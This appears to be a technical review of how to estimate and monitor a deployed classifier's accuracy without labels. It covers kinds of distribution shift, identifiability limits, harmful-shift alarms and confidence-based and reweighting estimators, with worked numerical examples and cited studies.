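# Monitoring a deployed classifier's accuracy without labels, and diagnosing the cause when it drops

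## Why accuracy has to be monitored without labels

Label-free accuracy monitoring uses only a deployed classifier's inputs and predictions to judge whether it still performs as well as it did in testing. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may classify a card payment as fraudulent or genuine, a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay, or a patient as at high or low risk of sepsis. Developers train it on examples whose correct class, or label, is known. They then measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on labeled examples held back from training. The measured accuracy applies to later use only while the new inputs and their labels follow the same distribution as the test examples.

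Monitoring compares a reference set with a production batch. The reference set is labeled data, from before deployment or from an earlier good period, on which the classifier's accuracy is known. A production batch is a group of inputs that the classifier receives in use, usually without labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music streaming service whose classifier predicts which users will stop renewing their subscriptions (churn). The operator divides the incoming data into windows, such as days or weeks, and each window is one production batch. For each user in the batch, the service has the recorded activity and the prediction, but doesn't yet know whether the user will renew.

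Ordinary software monitoring tracks availability, response times and error messages, and a classifier can pass all of those checks while its predictions get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes such silent failures as a main reason to monitor the predictions as well as the software.

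An operator can count the errors in each batch once its labels arrive, but in many uses they arrive late. Fraud is discovered after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback (a payment that the cardholder's bank reverses). Churn becomes apparent after a period of inactivity, and loan default happens months after the lending decision. In clinical prediction, labels can take years. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its label the blind period, and notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

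Other labels never arrive, often because of the classifier's own decisions. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that accuracy computed only on such cases can be biased, since it leaves out everyone the classifier turned away. Similarly, a blocked payment cannot produce a chargeback. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) reports that when the payments company Ant International compared three fraud models on one of its businesses, it let all three score transactions for eight weeks without acting on the scores, so that suspicious payments could go through and their outcomes could be observed. Few operators can afford to do that permanently. Where labels depend on expert judgment, as they often do in healthcare, the obstacle is the cost of obtaining them.

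Without labels or a monitor, the people who work with the predictions may be the first to notice a problem. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis model because nurses reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a change in the mix of patients as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

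### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of production data and that of the reference set. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for its correct label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y),$$

and the three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. The medical examples come from Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*.

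- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. A hospital trains a model on elderly patients and then uses it on younger ones, whom doctors diagnose by the same rules.
- Label shift: the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. An outbreak makes a disease more common, but the sick look as they did before.
- Concept shift: the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, possibly with no change in the inputs. New clinical guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

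Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse, because a new class mix also changes the chance that a given input belongs to a given class. In a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, for example, a certain set of findings might imply a 50% chance of it. By Bayes' rule, the same findings imply a 69% chance in a hospital where 20% of patients have sepsis. A model from the first hospital will understate the risk in the second, although sepsis looks the same in both. It is best to use the term concept shift only for changes that a new class mix does not explain.

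Real shifts are seldom of a single type. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic in which the disease becomes more common and its symptoms also change, through mutation or partly effective vaccines. This breaks the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift. Shifts in image data mostly affect the inputs, because people label images consistently. In tabular data, the relation between input and label often changes as well, because variables that affect the outcome are missing from the table, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024).

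Faults in the data pipeline also cause shifts. In the streaming example, the service computes each user's activity by joining a table of users to a table of events. If identifiers stop matching, the join fails for some users and the pipeline records their activity as zero. The production batch then looks as if these users had stopped listening, which would make them more likely to cancel, but the failed join doesn't change their true activity or their risk of cancelling. For the classifier this amounts to a concept shift, because a recorded zero no longer indicates the same risk of cancelling as it did in the reference set.

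### Why detecting a shift is not enough

Sounding an alarm whenever the inputs of a production batch differ from those of the reference set can mislead as a substitute for counting errors. One example uses census data, where a standard test problem is to predict from a person's survey record whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The data cover people over 16 with an income of at least $100 (*Explanation Shift*, 2023). *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) trained a classifier on 2018 records from California, applied it to other parts of the United States, and scored how far each place's average input lies from California's.

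| Place | Records | Input-shift score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (held out) | 39,133 | 0.019 | 17.1% |
| Oklahoma | 8,959 | 0.489 | 23.0% |
| South Dakota | 2,450 | 0.682 | 27.8% |
| West Virginia | 4,052 | 0.729 | 28.0% |
| Montana | 2,732 | 0.752 | 25.4% |
| Washington, DC | 2,094 | 0.761 | 14.9% |

Washington, DC has the largest shift in the table and the lowest error, below even California's. South Dakota has a slightly smaller shift, but the classifier gets more than a quarter of cases wrong there. Any threshold on this score that flags South Dakota also flags DC, and any threshold high enough not to flag DC misses every state where the error rose. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because each place has more than 2,000 records, which keeps the standard error below one percentage point. Cao chose these places partly for their error and shift, using one half of the data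 to choose them and the other half to measure them. The table therefore shows that such reversals happen in real data, but not how common they are.

Cao fitted a second model on California data to predict, from a person's record and the classifier's confidence, how likely the classifier was to be wrong. In DC this model overestimated the error by 2.1 percentage points. In South Dakota, where the error rose by 10.6 points, it underestimated the error by 9.2 points. If South Dakota merely had more of the people the classifier already tended to get wrong in California, the second model should have predicted most of the rise. The error probably rose because the relation between a person's record and income is different there. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) supports this explanation, since it reports a change in both the inputs and that relation between New York and South Dakota.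 However, its comparison uses New York rather than California, and Cao's second model is simple and may itself fit badly outside California.

Errors can also rise while the input distribution stays the same. Solozobov introduced artificial shifts into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and tried to detect them with a combination of label-free indicators. The indicators detected covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed concept shift whenever the input distribution did not change. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause this kind of undetected shift by changing their methods while keeping their payments ordinary-looking. Better indicators would not have helped, because a monitor without labels always needs some assumption about how inputs and labels may change together.

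### Harmful shifts, alarms and delay

What matters to an operator is the loss of accuracy, and some loss is usually bearable. The tolerance is the loss that the operator accepts before wanting an alarm. A harmful shift lowers accuracy by more than the tolerance; a benign shift does not. Podkopaev and Ramdas argued that monitors should be built around this distinction and not around the one between covariate and label shift. With $R_S$ for the error rate on reference data, $R_T$ for the error rate in production and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, a shift is harmful when

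$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon.$$

An operator can also set a fixed minimum accuracy, such as 80%. Cao allowed three percentage points above the California error, which gives an error limit of about 20.1%. Under that limit, the shift to South Dakota is harmful and the shift to DC is benign. With a tolerance of 11 points, both would be benign.

Even a large label shift can be benign. In one illustration by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the two classes form well-separated clouds of points, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. A classifier whose boundary lies midway between the clouds misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its accuracy is 97.7% under either mix. Accuracy does change when the error rate is higher for one class than for the other. For example, a fraud classifier that catches 60% of frauds and passes 99% of genuine payments is 98.6% accurate when 1% of payments are fraudulent and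 95.1% accurate when 10% are. Prati and de Faria regard an alarm in such a case as spurious, because the classifier treats each class exactly as before. By the definition above, with a tolerance of three points, the shift is harmful. An operator who agrees with Prati and de Faria should set the tolerance on the error rate within each class rather than on overall accuracy.

An alarm is the monitor's decision that accuracy has fallen by more than the tolerance. It is a false alarm if accuracy has not fallen that far, so an alarm about DC would be false even though the inputs there differ from California's. Published guarantees about false alarms don't always use this definition. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on alarms for batches whose inputs have the same distribution as the reference data. The proof doesn't cover benign shifts like DC's, where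 the inputs have changed but accuracy has held up. For those, the paper relies on experiments with 14 datasets.

False alarms waste time and can also cause engineers to miss a real drop in accuracy. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) often attached alerts to every feature and every prediction, then grew tired of the many alerts and silenced them.

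A monitor should be judged on its speed as well as its false alarms, since one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between the start of a harmful shift and the alarm. Reducing false alarms generally lengthens this delay, because the monitor has to wait for more evidence. Large drops in accuracy take less evidence to detect. For the scheme in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay shortens as the gap between the old and new error widens. Each check of the data is also another chance of a false alarm. A test is anytime-valid if its false-alarm guarantee holds however often and for however long the operator checks.

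### From estimate to response

An operator wants to know how accurate the classifier is now, whether its accuracy has fallen by more than the tolerance, and, if so, why. These are separate questions. A label-free estimate, which measures accuracy on a production batch without using that batch's labels, can be off by several points and still correctly show a large drop. A correct alarm may also give no indication of the cause.

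Monitoring is followed by confirmation, diagnosis and response. The monitor estimates accuracy on each production batch, or tests directly for a harmful drop, and raises an alarm if the evidence is strong enough. The operator then checks whether the drop is real, usually by paying for labels on a few recent inputs. If it is, the operator looks for what changed and which change lowered accuracy. The response depends on the cause. A changed population may call for retraining or recalibrating the classifier, but a failed join calls for repairing the table, because retraining on the zeros it produced would build the fault into the next version. It makes sense to leave the later stages until there is an alarm, since labels and engineers' time cost extra and collecting inputs does not.

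Published systems merge these steps or change their order. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels in every batch from the start, so its alarm is already based partly on the kind of evidence that a confirmation step would collect. Cao's system obtains labels when the inputs shift, and bases its alarm on those labels alone. Leest and colleagues use one set of simulations to estimate both current accuracy and how much lost accuracy each possible repair would recover.

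Naveed and colleagues found that software does much of the detecting and reporting, but people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating problems and responding to them. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Another 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 45 give no formal evaluation.

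## What unlabeled data can and cannot reveal about accuracy

A label-free estimate draws on the labeled reference set and the unlabeled inputs of the production batch. Even unlimited amounts of both can leave the classifier's accuracy on the batch undetermined. Suppose that inputs come in two types, A and B, and that on the reference set the classifier is correct for 95% of type A and 60% of type B. Type B makes up 10% of the reference set, so overall accuracy there is

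$$0.9\times 95\% + 0.1\times 60\% = 91.5\%.$$

In production, type B grows to 50% of inputs. If the relation between input and label is the same as before, accuracy falls to 77.5%, the average of 95% and 60%. But that relation may also have changed for type B. If the classifier is now correct on only 40% of type B inputs, accuracy falls to 67.5%.

The unlabeled data are identical in both cases. Half of the inputs are type B, and the classifier makes the same predictions with the same confidence, because its output depends only on the input. Any formula therefore gives the same estimate in both cases and is wrong in at least one of them. An operator who tolerates a drop of 20 points wants an alarm at 67.5% but not at 77.5%, and no monitor can distinguish the two cases using these data alone.

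### When the data determine accuracy

A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited supply of the available data would determine its value. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) establishes when accuracy is identifiable. It assumes that the operator knows exactly the reference distribution of inputs and labels, $P_S(X,Y)$, and the production distribution of inputs, $P_T(X)$, so there is no sampling error. The operator does not know the production label rule, $P_T(Y\mid X)$, which gives the probability of each label for a given input. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy is identifiable if and only if the two known distributions, together with the operator's assumptions about the shift, determine the label rule.

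One half of the proof is simple. If only one label rule is possible, the operator can use it to calculate the chance of an error on each input, and then average those chances over the production inputs.

For the other half, take a problem with classes 0 and 1, and suppose that two label rules fit everything the operator knows. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probability of class 1 under each rule. Now build a classifier $f$ that predicts 0 wherever $p(x)>q(x)$ and 1 wherever $p(x)<q(x)$. Wherever the rules differ, this classifier is wrong more often under $p$ than under $q$, and the gap between its two error rates is

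$$R_p(f)-R_q(f)=\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,P_T(x)\,dx > 0.$$

The data fit both rules, so they cannot settle which error rate is the true one.

Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift, because the same data can be consistent with two different accuracies and a method returns only one estimate. The result also implies that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the production data. Anyone who knew the label rule could build that classifier by predicting the most likely class for each input.

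The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two label rules, but an operator's classifier is already fixed. Two label rules may give it the same accuracy if its gains on some inputs offset its losses on others. In the example above, the operator needs only the accuracy on each type, not the full label rule. Assumptions about the classifier may therefore be useful, as well as assumptions about the shift.

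Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a parallel result for classifiers that list several plausible classes instead of choosing one. The operator wants the list to contain the true class in, say, 90% of the cases from each class. The method scores how badly each class fits the input and lists the classes that score below a threshold. Han and colleagues constructed two production distributions with the same inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only among inputs that fit it well, while in the other it also occurs among inputs that fit it badly, so that class needs a higher threshold.

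Without labels, a method produces the same lists for both distributions, so lists that are long enough for the harder case are longer than necessary for the easier one. A method can always reach 90% by listing every class, just as a monitor can avoid missing a harmful shift by raising an alarm on every batch. More unlabeled inputs do not help, because they only improve the estimate of the input distribution, which is the same in both cases. The result does not rule out guarantees that assume a link between the production data and the reference set.

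### What each assumption permits

Three assumptions are common, and each permits a different calculation.

| Assumption | What must hold | What the operator can calculate | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | Same $P(Y\mid X)$; every kind of production input also occurs in the reference set | Accuracy of any classifier | A changed label rule; new kinds of input |
| Label shift | Same $P(X\mid Y)$; classes differ enough in their inputs | Class frequencies, then accuracy of any classifier | Inputs within a class change |
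| Stable confidence | Same share of correct predictions at each confidence level | Accuracy of this classifier | Confidence becomes too high or too low |

Under covariate shift, the operator reweights the reference examples so that their mix matches the production batch:

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{S}\!\left[\frac{P_T(X)}{P_S(X)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq Y\}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over reference data, and the last factor is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In the example, each type-A example counts $0.5/0.9\approx 0.56$ times and each type-B example counts five times, which gives an error of 22.5% and the accuracy of 77.5%. The method requires overlap, meaning that every type in the batch must also appear in the reference data. If 20% of the batch belonged to a new type C, accuracy on type C could be anything from 0% to 100%, so overall accuracy would be uncertain by 20 points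 however large the reference set was.

The label rule can also change without any change in how individual cases turn out. Suppose a lender classifies loan applications, and half of the type-B applicants in the reference set are salaried and half are self-employed, but the lender does not record which. The classifier is correct for 80% of the salaried applicants and 40% of the self-employed, so its accuracy on type B is 60%. If all the type-B applicants in production are self-employed, that accuracy falls to 40%, even though each group repays as before. This is a concept shift in the recorded data, but if the lender recorded employment, it would be a covariate shift and reweighting would give the correct accuracy.

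Under label shift, the operator first estimates the new class frequencies. Take the earlier hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, and suppose that 90% of patients with sepsis show a certain set of findings, as do 10% of the others. A classifier that flags everyone with the findings is correct for 90% of each class, and it flags 18% of patients. Later it flags 26%. If $\pi$ is the new share of patients with sepsis, then

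$$0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.26,$$

so $\pi=20\%$, and accuracy is still 90%. The equation has a unique solution only because the classifier flags the two classes at different rates. With more classes, the corresponding condition is that no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends the calculation to populations in which class frequencies change by different amounts in different groups. The error rates within each class and group must stay fixed, and the operator must know each input's group.

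A rise in flags from 18% to 26% has other possible explanations, and each implies a different accuracy:

| Explanation | Patients with sepsis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: sepsis is more common and looks the same | 20% | 90% |
| Covariate shift: the findings are more common and imply the same risk | 14% | 86% |
| Neither: another illness gives the findings to more patients without sepsis | 10% | 82% |

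With a tolerance of three points, the operator needs an alarm under covariate shift or the other illness, but not under label shift. Input data can sometimes refute label shift. In this hospital, a flag rate above 90% would rule it out, because no mix of the two classes could produce one. But input data cannot confirm label shift, and they cannot refute covariate shift, which allows any change in the mix of inputs. The operator has to choose between these explanations using knowledge of the setting, such as whether another illness is going around.

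Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, whose proportions change. Covariate shift and label shift both fit the new inputs but imply different error rates. They say this holds for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because the two error rates are equal if the classes are equally common in the reference data and the classifier's boundary lies midway between the curves.

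Many classifiers attach a confidence to each prediction, and the third assumption is that these confidences are calibrated on the production batch, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The classifier's average confidence then equals its accuracy, whatever has happened to the inputs or the label rule. Calibration on the reference set is not enough, even under covariate shift. In the example with types A and B, a classifier that gave every prediction a confidence of 91.5% would be calibrated on the reference set, but its average confidence would stay at 91.5% while its accuracy fell to 77.5%. A more informative classifier, with 95% confidence on type A and 60% on type B, would correctly average 77.5% confidence, but it would overestimate accuracy by 10 points if the label rule for type B had changed. Garg and colleagues note that deep neural networks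 calibrated on reference data are seldom calibrated on a new kind of data. Checking calibration on the production batch requires labels.

### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

If the inputs do not change, all three assumptions lead to the same estimate, the accuracy on the reference set. Suppose type B stays at 10% of inputs while a new label rule lowers accuracy on type A from 95% to 70%. True accuracy is then 69%, but the label-free estimate is still 91.5%.

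No better statistic can solve this problem. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them, including the classifier's predictions, its confidence and its disagreements with another model. An alarm is therefore just as likely after the shift as before it. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each batch still has a 5% chance of an alarm after the shift, however far accuracy has fallen.

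Some papers call this case real drift and covariate shift virtual drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds mixture drift, in which the inputs and the label rule both change. A monitor can detect mixture drift because the inputs change, but its estimate of the accuracy drop may still be wrong, as the gap between 77.5% and 67.5% in the first example shows.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their monitor on concept shift by swapping the class labels of ten datasets according to a fixed scheme and leaving the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They measured detection by the probability that the monitor rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance. On nine datasets, this score stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth, a forest-type dataset called Covertype, it rose from 0.57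 to 0.79 because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs.

Changing the class frequencies instead pushed the score to 0.92 or more on seven datasets, although accuracy hardly changed. The monitor therefore responded to changes in the inputs, whether or not accuracy fell. Swapping labels wholesale is far more drastic than most real changes, but a milder concept shift would be just as hard to detect if the inputs stayed the same.

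*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a random share of labels changes regardless of the input. With two classes and 10% of labels reversed, a classifier's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 83.2%. This loss cannot be detected from the inputs, but it is easy to measure with labels because the operator needs to estimate only one overall rate.

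To detect this kind of concept shift, an operator needs information beyond the classifier's inputs. Labels provide it directly. A variable that the classifier does not use can also help, as employment records would in the lending example. Such a variable would not help if the guidelines for diagnosis had changed.

### Are natural shifts milder than the worst case?

The impossibility results allow any label rule, including rules that are unlikely in practice. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, observe that the true label rule is fixed and that no one chose it to make a particular classifier fail. This assumption is reasonable for photographs but less so for fraud, where people adapt their methods to get past the classifier.

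They use this observation to derive an upper limit on the error. They train a second, simple classifier $g$ to agree with the deployed classifier $f$ on reference inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on production inputs. Let $D_S(f,g)$ and $D_T(f,g)$ be the shares of reference and production inputs on which the two disagree. If the true labels are no more damaging to $f$ than $g$ is, then, apart from a margin for sampling error,

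$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+D_T(f,g)-D_S(f,g).$$

The limit almost always held on a range of image datasets, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The method can handle new kinds of input, so it relaxes the overlap requirement. But it assumes that the same labeling rule applies to both the reference and the production data. If the inputs do not change, $D_T$ equals $D_S$, and the limit stays at the reference error however much the labels change.

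Estimates based on confidence can also work well in practice. The estimator that Garg and colleagues proposed was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, but by an average of 18.3 points on photographs of non-living things that included subtypes absent from training. Rosenfeld and Garg found that three earlier estimators were accurate on average but often overestimated accuracy, and by more as true accuracy fell. It was not possible to tell from an individual estimate alone that it was wrong.

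This evidence comes mostly from images, where the label rule seldom changes. It may not apply to tabular data such as the census records, where Cao's model missed most of the rise in error in South Dakota.

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, also regard worst-case theory as too pessimistic, since many models do well on data quite unlike their training data. They study how to learn a classifier for the new data rather than how to estimate accuracy, but their example shows when unlabeled data can help. Points lie on a plane, and the learner knows that either the horizontal or the vertical position determines the class in both the old and the new data. If both positions separate the classes in the old data, the learner cannot tell from the old labels which position determines the class. Unlabeled new points can resolve this if only their vertical positions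 resemble the old ones. If both positions resemble the old ones but imply different classes, the learner needs a few new labels.

Relying on shifts being mild would be easier to justify if the visible change in the inputs indicated how much the label rule, $P(Y\mid X)$, had changed. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) reports that the observed covariate shift helped to predict the size of the unobserved change in $P(Y\mid X)$ in studies that apply effects estimated in one population to another. An operator would need to show that a similar relationship holds for their classifier, and it could not help when the label rule changes but the inputs stay the same.

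The most relevant evidence is a record of earlier shifts in the same deployment. Whenever late labels arrive, the operator can compare them with the estimate made at the time. The record should include large drops in accuracy, and the operator should check the worst misses as well as the average. The number of separate shifts matters more than the number of inputs, because a million inputs from one shift test the assumption only once. If an estimator has passed 20 independent shifts without a serious miss, its true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and that figure holds only if future shifts resemble past ones.

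## Estimating accuracy from confidence and from reweighted reference data

Most label-free estimates use the classifier's confidence in each prediction, reference labels reweighted to match the production batch, or both. The basic methods date from before 2025, and later work has tested them on new kinds of data, corrected some of their weaknesses and combined them.

### Calibration

A typical classifier gives every class a score, scales the scores so that they add up to 1, and predicts the class with the highest score. That highest score is its confidence. Write $Q$ for the confidence of a prediction and $C$ for its correctness, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration, introduced in the previous section, means that each confidence matches the share of correct predictions at that level:

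$$P(C=1\mid Q=q)=q\quad\text{for every } q.$$

A common measure of how far a classifier falls short of this, the expected calibration error, sorts $n$ labeled predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are their accuracy and mean confidence. Suppose a reference set of 1,000 predictions falls into two bins. The upper bin has 800 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are correct. The lower bin has 200 with a mean confidence of 0.70, and 40% of them are correct. The calibration error is $0.8\times 5+0.2\times 30=10$ percentage points. The classifier is overconfident, since its mean confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 80%.

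An operator can use the reference labels to correct the confidences. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to observed accuracy. Both reduce the calibration error on the reference set, but the correction may not work on the production batch.

### Three estimates from the same confidences

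Suppose the same classifier processes a production batch. More of its predictions fall into the lower bin than before, and the confidence in that bin is lower.

| | Reference set | Production batch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions in upper bin | 80% | 69% |
| Mean confidence in upper bin | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of predictions in lower bin | 20% | 31% |
| Mean confidence in lower bin | 0.70 | 0.60 |
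| Mean confidence overall | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 80% | unknown |

Average confidence (AC) estimates accuracy as the mean confidence on the batch, which is 84%. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2017 baseline for detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. The 84% estimate is suspect because the same calculation gives 90% on the reference set, where accuracy is only 80%. Neural networks are often overconfident like this. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) found that uncorrected confidence consistently overestimated performance in tests on images.

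Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the reference accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

$$80\%-(90\%-84\%)=74\%.$$

DoC assumes that the classifier is still overconfident by 10 points. Its estimate is closer to the true accuracy than AC's whenever more than half of that overconfidence remains, which in this example means whenever true accuracy is below 79%. Kivimäki and colleagues state that DoC can beat AC only if the overconfidence grows, but it can also do so if the overconfidence stays the same or shrinks by less than half.

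In the original version of DoC, published in 2021, Guillory and colleagues also trained a regression. They made several corrupted copies of the training data, measured accuracy and mean confidence on each, and learned how much accuracy to subtract for a given fall in confidence. The regression works only if real shifts resemble these artificial ones, and Garg and colleagues found a real shift on which it failed.

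Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts predictions instead of averaging their confidence. The operator chooses the threshold $t$ so that the share of reference predictions below it equals the reference error rate $R_S$. The share of production predictions below the same threshold is then the estimated error:

$$P_S(Q<t)=R_S,\qquad \widehat R_T=P_T(Q<t).$$

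In the example, the reference error is 20%, so the threshold lies between the two bins. In production, 31% of predictions fall below it, so the estimated accuracy is 69%.

The six-point fall in mean confidence lowers both the AC and DoC estimates by six points, but AC starts from 90% and DoC from 80%. The ATC estimate depends only on whether each confidence is above the threshold, not on how far it falls. If a prediction's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.60 and crosses the threshold, the estimated number of correct predictions falls by 0.35 under DoC and by 1 under ATC.

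ATC matches the reference accuracy because two mistakes cancel out. It treats all 800 predictions in the upper bin as correct, although 80 are wrong, and all 200 in the lower bin as wrong, although 80 are correct. If accuracy within each bin stays the same in production, every 1,000 predictions include 69 wrong ones in the upper bin and 124 correct ones in the lower bin, so the mistakes no longer cancel out. True accuracy is 74.5%, and ATC's estimate of 69% is 5.5 points too low. The estimate would be right if accuracy in the lower bin had fallen from 40% to about 22% while accuracy in the upper bin stayed the same.

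Without labels, the operator cannot tell which of these happened, and whether an alarm is raised can depend on the method. With a tolerance of eight points, ATC's estimated drop of 11 points raises an alarm, but DoC's estimated drop of six does not. AC estimates that accuracy rose by four points.

Garg and colleagues reported that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on image and language datasets. Later tests support this on many image datasets, but much less on tabular data and graphs. Kivimäki and colleagues reproduced the bias in the example above in a simulation. They generated confidences that were calibrated by construction, then gradually lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. AC's estimates were correct on average throughout, while ATC underestimated accuracy by a growing margin.

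### When average confidence is reliable

If the confidences are calibrated on production data, AC is an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The proof needs only the definition of calibration:

$$P(C=1)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(C=1\mid Q)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[Q].$$

Kivimäki and colleagues also proved that AC is consistent, meaning it converges to the true accuracy as the batch grows. The variance of the mean of $n$ independent confidences is at most $1/(4n)$.

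The accuracy of an individual batch also varies by chance. If the confidences are calibrated, each prediction is like the toss of a coin whose chance of heads is its confidence. The number of correct predictions then follows what statisticians call a Poisson binomial distribution, and the variance of the batch's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(1-Q_i).$$

For a batch of 500 in the earlier example, with confidences corrected to 0.90 and 0.40, this gives a 95% range of about 74.5% ± 3.2 points.

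Two of the paper's authors work at the University of Helsinki and two at NannyML, which develops monitoring software. In their simulations, about 95% of batches fell within such a range, while the fixed-width bands in NannyML's software were much too wide. But the simulated confidences were calibrated, and when calibration fails, the range can be narrow and centered on the wrong value.

The same authors also tested the case where nothing guarantees calibration. They created artificial data with two features and a mix of easy and hard inputs, then raised the share of hard inputs from 20% to 60% to produce a pure covariate shift. They trained seven kinds of classifier, corrected the confidences by isotonic regression on reference data, and estimated accuracy on batches of 500.

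When a straight line was the best boundary between the classes, accuracy fell by three to four points. AC was off by 1.3 points on average, DoC by 1.6 and ATC by 4.9. When the best boundary was curved, the average errors rose to 4.2 points for AC, 4.3 for DoC and 12.6 for ATC. Using uncorrected confidences lowered ATC's error there to 8.6 points.

Two simple classifiers caused most of the increase in AC's error. One was logistic regression, which cannot fit a curved boundary. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, and AC missed almost the whole drop, with an error of 26.8 points. The published accuracies are consistent with a classifier that is right on about 94% of easy inputs and 24% of hard ones but is about equally confident on both. A shift toward hard inputs would then lower accuracy but barely change mean confidence. LightGBM, a more flexible classifier, still had an accuracy of 86.9%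 after the largest shift, and AC was off by only 1.1 points.

Across all the classifiers and degrees of shift, the correlation between AC's error and the calibration error was at least 0.98. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes covariate shift as the assumption that AC and ATC need, but the logistic regression shows that this assumption is not enough.

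### Reweighting the reference set

Importance weighting does not need the classifier's confidence. As in the earlier example with types A and B, it gives more weight to reference examples that are more common in production, and then measures accuracy on the weighted examples. Real inputs seldom fall into two known types, so the operator has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a second classifier to tell production inputs from reference inputs. If $d(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that an input $x$ comes from production, the weight is

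$$w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of reference and production inputs. With 10,000 reference inputs and 1,000 production inputs, type B accounts for 1,000 of the former and 500 of the latter. A good second classifier therefore gives type B a probability of one third. The weight is $10\times 0.5=5$, the same as in the earlier calculation.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. A reference set of 1,000 has only 100 examples of type B, which must represent half of the production batch, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 250 labeled production inputs. If some production inputs are very rare in the reference set, a few examples can largely determine the estimate. Much of the existing theory assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that the operator knows them exactly (*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation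 and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2026), but neither is guaranteed in monitoring.

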